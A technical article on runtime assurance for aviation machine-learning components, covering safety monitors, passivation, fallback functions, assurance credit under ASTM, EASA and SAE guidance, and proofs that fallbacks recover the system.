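# Switching a machine-learning component off and falling back to a simpler function in runtime assurance architectures

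## What a runtime assurance architecture is and what passivation means

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe in operation by monitoring a function that nobody can fully verify and replacing it when it misbehaves. Control engineers and aviation researchers developed the method and now see it as a way to fly machine-learning software that they could not certify by the usual route. A *learned component*, such as a neural network that steers an aircraft, is in control most of the time. Simpler, verified parts surround it: a *safety monitor* that determines from moment to moment whether the learned component may stay in control, a switch that carries out that decision, and one or more *fallback functions* that can take over and keep the aircraft safe, though usually less capably. Cutting off the learned component in this way is called *passivation*.

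The reference design comes from ASTM International, which publishes industry standards. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) uses the term "complex function" for the learned component, because the same wrapper can hold any unverified software or hardware, and "recovery function" for the fallback. A human can fill either role.

### Why a neural network resists the usual proof

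Engineers normally establish the safety of aircraft software before it flies. They write down what the software must do, break the requirements down until a programmer can code them, trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and test the code against each requirement. They remove or justify any code that traces to no requirement. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, calls for records of this work, which together support the claim that the software does what its specification requires and nothing more.

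Little of this carries over to a neural network. Its program code is short and performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the network is used for. The behaviour comes from the weights, which are numbers set by training on examples, and engineers can't identify which weights implement a given requirement. Running every line of the code in a test doesn't help much either, because a single input can do that, and the result reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

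The first edition of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), listed the difficulties as requirements, traceability, test cases and the "elimination of unintended functionality". Regulators still see much the same problem. In September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that passing requirements down from the whole system to its parts may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and training that produced it. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls certification based on requirements unsuitable for these systems.

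Flight testing cannot show that a failure is "extremely improbable", a label that commercial aviation reserves for failures with a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Hobbs and colleagues also cite attempts to prove directly that neural controllers are safe, but judge that the networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

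The wrapper gets round this by changing what needs proving. Suppose a learned component drives a car towards a wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so braking will still save it as long as

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*.

A monitor that applies the brakes before this inequality fails will prevent the car from hitting the wall, whatever the learned component commands. For example, at 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 40 metres from the wall. The proof requires facts about the brakes, the speed and the distance, but none about the network.

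Hobbs and colleagues, who work through a version of this example, describe the wrapper in general as a mapping from the system's state, *x*, and the learned component's proposed command, *u*_des, to the command sent to the machinery, *u*_act. Engineers can call the wrapper assured if *u*_act is safe for every possible *u*_des. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The wrapper therefore has to keep the system in *recoverable states*, those from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

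Because the proof leaves out the learned component, developers can retrain that component without repeating the proof. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the car and its brakes, and it covers only safety. In an aircraft, the wrapper can keep a network that flies badly within limits, but it doesn't make the network fly well. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a decent learned component. How much of the usual certification evidence the wrapper can replace depends partly on its *design assurance level*, aviation's grade of development rigour from A (the most demanding) to E.

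### From Simplex to the ASTM standards

The idea is older than the current interest in machine learning. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems while they were running. Anyone who installs a new controller on a running system wants a proven one to fall back on, which explains much of the design. Lui Sha brought the architecture to aerospace in 2001 in "Using simplicity to control complexity". A high-assurance controller, simple enough to verify, protects a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify. Sha also saw a use for it in semiconductor manufacturing, where the main aim would be better performance rather than safety.

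Clark and others at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name "run time assurance" to the scheme in 2013. Two years later, Schierman and others extended it by considering several fallback functions inside one wrapper, where Sha had one, and by placing wrappers at every level of control, from the inner loop that stabilises an aircraft up to mission planning for a fleet. In a 2016 paper on cheap off-the-shelf autopilots for small aircraft, Hook and others added that engineers can claim partial credit for whatever checking they have already done on the function inside the wrapper, rather than treat it as a complete black box, which matters when that function is a learned component.

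ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft turned this work into a standard in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The first edition covered the flight behaviour of drones. The second dropped the word "flight" from its title and refers to a "larger system" that the wrapper protects, which can be a whole aircraft or, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, just its propulsion. It also allows several monitors to work side by side. The 2021 edition is still current and is listed in ASTM's 2026 volume.

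### One control cycle through the architecture

A control system works in cycles, reading its sensors, computing a command and sending it to the machinery many times a second. The following example traces one cycle through the parts of ASTM's architecture, in an aircraft that flies under a learned autopilot with a conventional one as its fallback.

Sensor data first reach the *input manager*, which has to catch bad values before the other parts of the wrapper act on them. Only some of the data come from sources with enough evidence behind them to count as assured. In one of ASTM's examples, a compass sensor sends its heading as a 32-bit integer, which can hold over four billion values, though only 0 to 360 make sense. The input manager marks anything else as invalid. It also compares independent measurements against a known model of how they should behave together. If the altimeter shows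 a steep climb while the vertical-speed sensor shows a descent, one of them is wrong. The input manager then sends the cleaned data, with a record of their accuracy and delay, to the safety monitor and the fallback function. The fallback function may accept data only from the input manager.

The learned component meanwhile computes its own command, possibly using sensors not trusted for use in the wrapper, and sends it to the switch. ASTM lets designers have the monitor check this command directly, observe what the aircraft does, or do both. If the monitor checks the command, it receives a copy through the input manager, which tests the copy without altering the behaviour it represents.

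The monitor then applies two limits. The *predefined bounds* enclose the conditions in which the system is acceptably safe, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside the bounds so that the fallback has room to act. While the aircraft stays within the trigger threshold, the monitor selects the learned component and the switch passes its command through. The monitor must make exactly one selection and the switch must have exactly one source at all times, so the aircraft always receives a single, unblended command.

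The fallback cannot be idle even in a cycle that doesn't use its output, because ASTM requires that output to be available at the moment of selection. In the Simplex designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the fallback continuously computes a safe command, and the switch discards it until the fallback is needed.

If the learned autopilot pushes the nose down for no good reason, the data take the same route as before, but this time the aircraft's descent crosses the trigger threshold and the monitor selects the fallback. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor follows a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. The switch then sends the conventional autopilot's command to the control surfaces. The learned autopilot may keep computing nose-down commands, but they no longer reach the control surfaces.

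The fallback now flies the aircraft in what ASTM calls the recovery region, between the trigger threshold and the predefined bounds. If it brings the aircraft back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the learned component once that component's output is acceptable again. The aircraft may also stay in the recovery region, safe but under the fallback's control, because the fallback cannot bring it back inside the threshold or because the learned component is still producing bad commands. If the fallback cannot hold the aircraft within the predefined bounds, the wrapper has failed.

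All of this presupposes a monitor that can detect the trouble and a fallback that can deal with it. ASTM gives the condition as a formula. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each fallback has design-time evidence that it works, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the corresponding sets for the monitors. The *coverage* of the system is

(*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …),

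the conditions in which at least one working fallback and at least one working monitor exist. The formula alone does not guarantee that the monitor on duty will pick the fallback that works there, and Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable one. The learned component's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions for which its developers built it, may well be wider than the coverage. A vision system might land in fog that defeats every available fallback. The designer must then build another fallback or keep the aircraft out of fog.

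### What counts as passivation

EASA uses the term "passivation" in its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024. If engineers cannot open the "AI black box" far enough, one remedy EASA suggests is to monitor the output in real time, with "passivation of the AI-based system with recovery through a traditional backup system". The concept paper is preliminary guidance without the force of regulation, and EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment.

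Passivation means removing the learned component's influence on the system, whether or not the component keeps computing. In one of the sequences in ASTM's standard, the component has to keep running, because the monitor restores it once its output has returned to within the trigger threshold. Switching the component off is one way to passivate it, but a crude one if nothing takes its place. An aircraft whose autopilot stops is not obviously safer than one whose autopilot is wrong, which is why EASA's phrase pairs passivation with recovery.

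Correcting the learned component's individual outputs is also different from passivation, although Hobbs and colleagues count it as runtime assurance. They call it safety filtering. In its typical form, the wrapper sends the safe command *u* closest to the learned component's desired command *u*_des, minimising ‖*u* − *u*_des‖. Suppose the learned component commands 40 degrees of bank when only 30 are safe. A filter sends 30, while passivation discards the command and uses the fallback's instead, which might level the wings. Filters give smoother control because commands change gradually near the limit, but they need more computation. They also leave the learned component in the loop, so a network with a serious fault could keep steering for as long as the filter finds safe commands to substitute.

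A warning does not reduce a component's influence on the system. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit audio called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times radioed the order to recover. The unconscious pilot could not respond. At about the third radio call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat the system as an example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the untrusted component.

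EASA makes a similar distinction. Besides automatic passivation, it suggests that designers may let the user switch the learned function off so that erroneous outputs do not become a distraction. This can be sensible for a function that advises a flight crew, but it offers no protection when the user has not noticed the error. It also offers none in the operations that the proposed Issue 03 adds, where there may be no user present.

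### Temporary and terminal fallbacks

ASTM's 2017 edition divided fallbacks by whether the learned component can get control back after a passivation. A *temporary* fallback returns control, and a *terminal* one keeps it until the flight ends. The F-16 system's fallback is temporary, since the pilot resumes control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a terminal fallback from a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, in which the wrapper ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area.

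The 2021 edition puts more emphasis on returning to the learned component. Its definition of the safety monitor allows the monitor to command the switch to a fallback "or back to the Complex Function", and a separate requirement says the monitor must support that transition. ASTM also says, in its advice on fallbacks, that reactivating the learned component may not be possible or desirable. The requirement is awkward for a designer who wants *one-shot passivation*, which lasts until the end of the mission or until maintenance, with no automatic return. But ASTM expects users to tailor the architecture to their application, and a return transition that only a maintenance crew can enable would arguably satisfy the requirement.

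Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the triggering condition clears, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a human operator's approval. A latched fallback can still be temporary, as it is in the F-16 system. In one-shot passivation, nothing can release the latch before the mission ends.

This choice affects much of the remaining design. Allowing the learned component to return preserves *availability*, the share of operating time in which its service is in use, and limits the harm from a *nuisance trigger*, a passivation that safety did not require. It also restores control to a component that may still have the same fault, and near the threshold it can lead to *chattering*, rapid repeated switching between the learned component and the fallback. One-shot passivation avoids both problems, but a single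 false alarm in the first minute of a flight then disables the learned component for the rest of the flight. Even ASTM's first edition, which allowed temporary fallbacks, cautioned that repeated interventions in one mission may be a sign that the wrapped function is not working properly.

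## Establishing what safety credit the wrapper can earn

A developer who builds a wrapper around a learned component expects to be allowed to certify that component with less evidence than its function would otherwise require. Engineers call this reduction *assurance credit*. Without it, the developer may have a safer aircraft but still has to certify a neural network by methods that do not suit it. It therefore helps to know how much credit is available before choosing a fallback or setting a trigger.

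### Sharing the assurance levels

Safety engineers use the worst possible consequence of a function's failure to set both a limit on how often it may fail and its design assurance level. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. For conventional software, the level affects how thorough testing must be under DO-178C. Level C tests must execute every statement, while level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

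A learned component with no wrapper must meet both the failure-rate and the assurance-level requirements in full. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, think this is unlikely to be acceptable for any function of moderate or higher criticality. Engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a neural network fails, and no agreed way to show that it meets a given assurance level. EASA and the company Daedalean claimed in 2020 that they could determine failure rates for a network in a safety-critical aviation task, but withheld the explanation of their method.

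Aircraft designers already have two ways to reduce this burden on a complex function. In an *active-monitor* design, a simple monitor checks the function and disconnects its output when it is wrong. The monitor typically gets level A and the complex function level C. Nothing takes over after a disconnection, so the design suits only functions the aircraft can do without. A *backup* design provides a replacement. ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the industry's guidelines for developing civil aircraft, allows level A for the main function and level C for its backup, and a designer could reverse these levels when the main function is learned. But this backup acts only if the main function detects its own failure and hands over, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned functions can do so.

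Runtime assurance combines the two designs. For example, if a learned function guides an aircraft to the runway, a wrong command close to the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the function as a whole needs level A. The monitor, the switch and the fallback inherit that level, and the learned component gets level C. This would be ordinary practice if the component were conventional software, but even level C is hard to interpret for a neural network, because running every statement proves so little about it.

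The designer also has to decide where the learned component ends. A neural network usually comes with ordinary code that prepares its inputs and tidies its outputs, and some of that code does the same work as a monitor, such as rejecting out-of-range values. Fenn and colleagues warn against putting the monitor in the same package and feeding it the prepared inputs. If everything in the package is at level C, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the function it watches. If everything is at level A, the developer has to assure the network to level A too and loses the credit. They propose separating the work by purpose. Checks that the monitor relies on go into an assured input function outside the package, and routine steps such as rescaling the data stay inside at the lower level.

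### Three conditions on the credit

According to Fenn and colleagues, current aviation processes attach three conditions to a level A wrapper:

- The developer must assure the learned component to at least level C.
- The wrapper must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned component, under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the learned component may cause the monitor to fail.

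They think engineers can in principle protect the monitor, because they know how to isolate functions from each other, for instance by keeping them in separate partitions of a computer. They are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two conditions for a learned component.

The doubt about level C comes from the missing methods. EASA has proposed *learning assurance*, a process that examines the data, the training and the trained model instead of requirements and code. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues judged that learning assurance did not yet support highly critical applications.

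Complete detection is harder still, and the difficulty depends on what the monitor observes. A monitor that checks the network's inputs has to recognise those that the network will handle badly. Range checks catch impossible values, but not a valid image that the network misreads. Many monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data are themselves learned, so the developer would have to assure a second network to trust the first. Checking whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain requires a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write when the input is a camera image. The network can also fail on some inputs that closely resemble the training data, and it is hard to specify a monitor for these because nobody knows about them beforehand.

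If the monitor checks outputs instead, it doesn't have to predict what the network will do with each input. But the developer has to define a safe output, which can be difficult if the monitor has no access to the situation that produced it. Timing is also a problem, because a network on fast specialised hardware may run ahead of the monitor, which then compares a new command with an outdated expected output.

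A monitor can also have its own sensor for conditions known to degrade the network, such as poor light for a vision system trained in good visibility. This works to the extent that developers know which conditions matter. They mostly learn this while building the network, and Fenn and colleagues point out that a level A monitor may therefore switch at limits that engineers established with less rigour than level A requires.

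These objections matter most for perception. In aviation, a "failure condition" is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, not a fault inside the software, so a monitor can sometimes detect it without knowing anything about the network. In the braking example, distance and speed were enough. The F-16's ground collision system works similarly, comparing the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data, and Fenn and colleagues cite it as compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation. But the argument requires a trusted measurement of the danger. If only the learned component can detect obstacles, the monitor has no independent way to detect that it missed one.

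A fallback does not by itself earn safety credit. In 2021, Damour and others proposed a drone collision avoidance design that replaces a large lookup table with neural networks and keeps the table only for inputs on which the networks are known to perform poorly. Although the table resembles a conventional fallback, each part handles its own share of the inputs, so nothing replaces the networks if they go wrong within theirs. Fenn and colleagues therefore give the networks no reduction in assurance level. They add that if the table could replace the networks everywhere, one might ask why the aircraft needs the networks at all. In this design the networks save a good deal of memory and power, which is a reason to use them but not a safety benefit.

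### Taking the credit only once

Designers can put one wrapper around a whole flight-control system and another around a network inside it, but Fenn and colleagues hold that they may take the credit only once. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer has a level A guidance function and an independent level A system that can detect its errors and take over. This lets the manufacturer order the guidance system from a supplier to level C. The supplier then puts a monitor and a fallback around the network inside the guidance system and wants to lower the network's level again. Under the rule it cannot, because the manufacturer has already used the credit.

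Without such a limit, developers could nest wrappers until the innermost component needed no assurance. The inner wrapper may still be worth building because it can catch errors before they reach the outer one, but it does not reduce the evidence the supplier must provide for the network. The manufacturer and supplier therefore have to agree early which of them is claiming the reduction. If both claim it in separate documents, nobody may notice the double claim until someone assesses the whole aircraft.

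### Whether the wrapper replaces the component's own assurance

A level C learned component still needs level C evidence. People disagree about whether a wrapper could remove the need for any evidence about the component.

ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the evidence that developers gather before a system enters service. It places the burden of assurance on the wrapper, whose parts must meet the level that the system safety analysis requires. ASTM also advises starting with a decent learned component, but this is meant to help the aircraft perform well, not to supply the evidence that an authority will want.

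Brat and Pai (2023) take a stricter view in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a report for NASA that offers preliminary recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration and industry standards bodies. In their view, the wrapper's assurance must match the severity of the worst effect it is there to prevent, and may never be lower than the learned component's. They also state that using a wrapper "does not replace or eliminate" the assurance obligations of the function inside it. Fenn and colleagues' level C floor is consistent with this view, but it is not independent support because Pai is an author of both works.

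ASTM's position has a simple argument behind it. If the wrapper keeps the aircraft safe whatever the learned component commands, evidence about the component adds nothing to safety. The argument is sound for a perfect wrapper. For an imperfect one, the quality of the component matters, as a calculation made for illustration shows. Let the learned component issue a dangerous command λ times per flight hour, and let *p* be the probability that the wrapper fails to deal with it. If the two kinds of failure are independent, dangerous commands get through at a rate of

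λ × *p* per flight hour.

Suppose the rate of errors that the wrapper fails to catch must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the component errs once an hour, the wrapper can fail at most once in a billion demands. If there is evidence that the component errs only once in a thousand hours, the wrapper can fail a thousand times as often, or once in a million demands.

Two things weaken this argument for Brat and Pai's position. There is no accepted way to measure λ for a neural network, so assuring the component would make its development more rigorous but wouldn't provide a value for λ. Designers also can't assume that the network and the monitor will fail independently, since fog that impairs one may also impair the other. Brat and Pai recommend that conditions that impair the learned component should not be able to disable the monitor. They also want developers to analyse how the monitor itself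 could contribute to a hazard, because a wrapper that can disconnect a working function can cause harm.

The two positions differ least in cases like the braking example, where the danger is simple to measure, and most where the monitor has to judge the network's perception. For a level A function on a civil aircraft, a developer would be wise to plan on the stricter view. A developer who wrongly assumes full substitution will have to produce the missing evidence late, possibly for a network trained without keeping the necessary records.

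### What EASA lets passivation make up for

EASA takes a position between the two. Issue 02 of its concept paper allows passivation to make up for some missing evidence about the learned component, but names the kinds of evidence. They are learning assurance and explainability, which means giving people usable information about how the system reaches its results. EASA accepts that for some applications it may be impractical to cover all the objectives in these two areas. Its remedy is *safety risk mitigation*, which it sets out in two objectives:

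- **SRM-01:** Once applicants have defined the activities for every other part of the guidance, they should determine whether they cover the explainability and learning assurance objectives sufficiently. If not, they need a further, dedicated layer of protection that brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
- **SRM-02:** Applicants should establish the means of mitigation that they identified under SRM-01.

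For SRM-01, EASA expects applicants to consider how far they have covered explainability and learning assurance, any relevant in-service experience, how critical the learned component is, and how much authority it has relative to the human user. Applicants are more likely to need mitigation when the component is more critical or has more authority, and the mitigation should be proportionate to what remains unknown.

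For SRM-02, EASA suggests the two measures already described: automatic passivation with a backup, and an off switch for the user. Applicants should examine the mitigation as part of the safety assessment and, where necessary, set safety requirements for it and verify them. These requirements may include independence from the learned component, much as Fenn and colleagues require protection for the monitor.

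Passivation cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, in information security or in the ethics-based objectives. Engineers use the safety assessment to work out which failures matter, so without one they do not know what the monitor has to catch. An attacker who can alter the data that feed both the network and the monitor may defeat both. And a monitor that keeps an aircraft within its limits does not prevent the improper use of personal data, for example.

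A separate restriction in Issue 02 affects the level A example. Until EASA has more experience, it will accept only applications whose *AI/ML constituents* contain no items at level A or B. A constituent consists of a learned model and the hardware and software around it. EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents".

On a strict reading, this rules out the credit, because the network is an item within a constituent, its function needs level A, and lowering it to C would be a reduction. On a narrower reading, EASA forbids only distributing levels among items inside the package, and a designer may still give the whole package level C because a level A wrapper surrounds it. The word "within" favours the narrower reading, which also resembles the rule that developers may take the credit only once. On either reading, a level A monitor must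 be outside the package, or the package would contain a level A item. An applicant with a level A function should get EASA's agreement on the reading before basing a design on it.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Issue 03, the successor to Issue 02, is still a proposal. EASA released it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to "Level 3" systems, which operate with a remote human user or none at all.

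The change affects the purpose of monitoring. Issue 02 used safety risk mitigation to cover missing evidence. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, describes it as a way to manage advanced automation that has little or no direct human oversight. For some Level 3 systems, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. For others, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human, which sounds much like a safety monitor.

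mefby also describes a new kind of credit. If a learned system makes operations safer overall, its developer may apply to lower the required assurance level by one step. A dedicated EASA board would judge the case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. The developer earns this credit by showing a benefit, not by building a wrapper, and it would be no help with a level A function, whose failure is by definition catastrophic.

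EASA's binding rules are further off. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them and are built by supervised or unsupervised machine learning. Reinforcement learning is to follow, so this first proposal excludes a flight controller that learned by trial and error. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

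The clearest indications on monitoring and fallback come from EASA's September summary of its framework for Asian and Pacific authorities. The summary calls for a workable human role, with provision for alerts, override and recovery, and for developers to detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. It does not require automatic passivation. The part of the EU's AI Act to which the proposal responds does not require it either. Under the Act, developers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and people should be able to interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a safe stop.

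Industry is meanwhile writing its own standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI, numbered ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. The standard mainly covers the development process. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, wrote in 2023 that its guidance on architecture was "largely implicit", which would leave developers to justify the choice of monitor and fallback, and the credit for them, in their own safety case.

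For now, developers allocate assurance levels under ARP4754B, the current edition of the general guidelines for aircraft development. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) added non-binding recommendations on applying them. EASA can also attach special conditions to an individual certification project, and its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that it was already applying the first two concept papers this way. Developers who want credit for a wrapper therefore have to negotiate it for each project.

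## Choosing a fallback function and proving that it is enough

A designer can claim credit for a wrapper only if its fallback works wherever the learned component might fail. To establish that, the designer has to search the component's whole intended range of operation for conditions where no fallback would work, not just demonstrate the fallback in level flight and good weather.

### Finding the gaps in coverage

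Nagarajan and colleagues describe a procedure for this, which comes down to five steps:

1. Write down where the learned component is supposed to operate, in measurable terms such as speed, control authority, field of view or sensor range.
2. At each operating point in that range, look for a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback.
3. At the same point, look for a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe.
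4. Where either is missing, build it or forbid operation there.
5. Restrict the learned component to the points that have both.

Suppose a learned autopilot steers a delivery drone by camera. The monitor measures the distance to obstacles with lidar, a laser rangefinder, and the fallback flies the drone home by satellite navigation. Both work over open country in clear weather. Between tall buildings, the satellite signal drops out, so the fallback cannot fly the drone home even though the monitor can still detect trouble. In fog, the fallback still works, but the lidar is unreliable, so the monitor may not trigger it. The developer might add a second fallback that climbs until the satellite signal returns, and forbid flight in fog.

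A ban on flying in fog is hard to apply because fog can form after take-off. Brat and Pai recommend that the fallback cover all foreseeable operating conditions, and that developers check whether the conditions they assumed for it match those it will operate in. The drone therefore also needs a way to detect worsening visibility and turn back while the lidar still works.

### Proving that the fallback recovers the system

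A fallback designed for an operating point may be unable to recover the system from the state in which it takes over. Brat and Pai want developers to verify that the fallback is correct and safe from "any viable system state" once the monitor has detected a violation. Testing a few starting states cannot show this, so control engineers compute a *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a controller is certain to bring the system to stable operation. A fallback must also keep the system within its predefined bounds on the way.

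Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, chose a fallback for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path, and proved in two stages that the fallback is enough. It is a conventional controller that steers towards a point further along the path. They describe the robot's state by its sideways distance from the path and the error in its heading.

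The first stage finds a small ellipse of states around the path in which neighbouring trajectories always converge. A robot that enters the ellipse stays there and settles onto the path. The second stage divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, software computes an envelope that contains the first 3.5 seconds of every trajectory that starts there. If the whole envelope stays within one metre of the path and reaches the ellipse, every state in the cell is recoverable. Otherwise the software splits the cell and repeats the check, up to a fixed limit, and leaves out any cell that still fails.

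The team repeated the second stage for different path curvatures because a sharp bend makes recovery harder. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and relies only on cells that passed for every curvature it may meet during the recovery. The proof took about 100 minutes per controller setting on a laptop, but the check on the robot averages 0.03 milliseconds.

Jäger and colleagues then reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 simulated runs. The simulation used the same equations as the proof, and the robot always stayed within a metre of the path. On the real robot, with the monitor again checking only one control step ahead, the largest deviations ranged from 5 to 11 metres. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Checking 15 steps ahead kept the robot within 0.7 metres, but the team found that margin by experiment,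 so the evidence that the fallback is sufficient on the real robot comes from tests as well as the proof.

### Kinds of fallback

Fallbacks range from a full replacement for the learned component to a controlled crash. They differ in what they need, how long they can last and whether they can bring the system to a state where the learned component can be switched back on.

| Fallback | What it needs | How long it can last | Can it reach a state that permits return? |
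|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent conventional function | Trusted sensors and a proof across the learned component's whole range | The rest of the mission | Usually |
| Reduced "limp home" function | A simpler task that is still safe, and a destination within reach | Until fuel or battery runs low | Often, if its reduced abilities are enough to get there |
| Holding or stopping | A safe place to wait | While energy lasts, or while the stopping place remains safe | Usually after holding; after stopping, only if the vehicle can safely restart |
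| Ending the mission | Somewhere to come down without hurting anyone | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Human | An alert person with information, working controls and enough time | Hours for a pilot on board; as long as the data link lasts for a remote one | Yes, if the person can stabilise the system |

An equivalent conventional function is the easiest fallback to use, but it has to match the learned component everywhere. Brat and Pai also accept a backup that delivers a reduced service. Such a fallback can be safe at every moment and still fail to complete its task. Suppose a drone is 12 kilometres from base with 20 minutes of battery left. At 15 metres per second it gets home in about 13 minutes. If the fallback can manage only 8 metres per second, the trip takes 25 minutes and the battery runs out on the way. Remaining energy should therefore be one of the dimensions of coverage, and the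 designer needs either a larger reserve or another fallback that lands the drone early.

Holding suits vehicles that can wait easily. A ship can keep its position and a helicopter can hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. Holding gives the system or a remote operator time to find a better solution, but the original problem remains, so a designer who chooses it also has to plan for when the vehicle runs low on energy.

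The terminal fallback in ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) study of cargo drones, depends on where the drones fly. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a small aircraft over unpopulated land poses less risk than authorities assume for certified aircraft. Because this holds only while the drone stays over such land, the wrapper ends the flight at a geofence, a boundary stored on board, before the drone can reach a populated area. DLR also plans a safety monitor and safe termination for its Air Dolly, a 450-kilogram gyrocopter meant to demonstrate carrying up to 200 kilograms of cargo.

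Ending a flight safely requires setting aside an area where the drone can come down. Guidance on dipul, Germany's online platform for drone operators, provides for a contingency volume, in which the remote pilot deals with a drone that has strayed from its planned flight. The flight must be terminated by the time the drone reaches the outer edge of this volume, and the drone should come down in the ground risk buffer beyond it. For example, a drone that cuts its motors at a height of 100 metres while flying outwards at 20 metres per second falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 90 metres, ignoring wind and air resistance. The buffer must be at least that wide, and wider if a parachute lets the drone drift.

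A human is the most flexible fallback and the hardest to guarantee. Nagarajan and colleagues note that flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a safety pilot to handle whatever else goes wrong. Kannan, one of the paper's authors, gave an example from two decades of flying an experimental aircraft, in which a neural network learned how the real aircraft differed from its design model while a safety pilot stood ready to take over. But a safety pilot expects trouble and has little else to do, unlike a driver who has been reading for an hour. The F-16 pilot who passed out could not have taken over at all.

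### Perception without machine learning

The braking example worked because a simple sensor could measure the danger. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory version in which a robot compares its braking distance with the distance to anything its laser detects. This rule is too crude for a road, where a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for another moving vehicle. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would rarely be available for use. The camera image contains the missing information, but the car needs a neural network to extract it because nobody can write a simple rule that does so from raw pixels.

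Such systems therefore mostly hand control to a human driver or trigger emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues point out that either can be hazardous. The driver may not react in time, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Some faults allow a milder response, such as switching to a backup sensor when a camera fails or filtering the image in fog. These measures don't help when the network misreads a clear image of something unusual, such as an overturned truck.

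Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work on a fallback that detects obstacles without machine learning. They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which groups lidar points by their geometry. Its detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles must be taller for the guarantee to apply, and this sets a safe speed. For illustration, let *k* be 0.02 and *b* 0.1 metres. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 30 metres away. With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop within that distance from about 17 metres per second, or 62 kilometres per hour, before any allowance for reaction time.

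The team tested the design in a driving simulator by making a learned driving system fail to detect a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs, while the car with the lidar fallback stopped every time. The car didn't need to stop when the obstacle was in the next lane, but the lidar fallback had no lane information and could only brake to a full stop, so the car completed only one run in ten.

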